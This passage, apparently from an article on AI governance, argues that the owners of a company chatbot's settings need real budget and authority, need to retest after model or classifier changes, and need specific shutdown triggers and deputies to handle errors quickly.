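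Naming an owner can also create a new crumple zone. A junior product manager who owns the threshold on paper but can't pay for a better guardrail or delay a launch is only there to take the blame. The owner needs the budget and authority to change the decision, and shouldn't be someone whose bonus depends mainly on how many conversations the chatbot handles. Vetrugno argues that a company's directors don't have to understand every output to be accountable for it, but they need a structure for controlling the system that produces it.

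Owners have to revisit their decisions when the system changes. A developer may replace the model, or a supplier may retrain its classifier, and the tests that justified the old settings may no longer apply. The contract should require notice of such changes, and the owner should repeat the tests before accepting the new version.

The trigger for a shutdown should be specific enough that nobody has to call a meeting. The bank could set it at two confirmed wrong deadlines in one day, then switch off that subject and send customers to staff until someone finds the cause. The duty manager also needs a deputy with the same access, so that an error discovered on Saturday doesn't continue until Monday.
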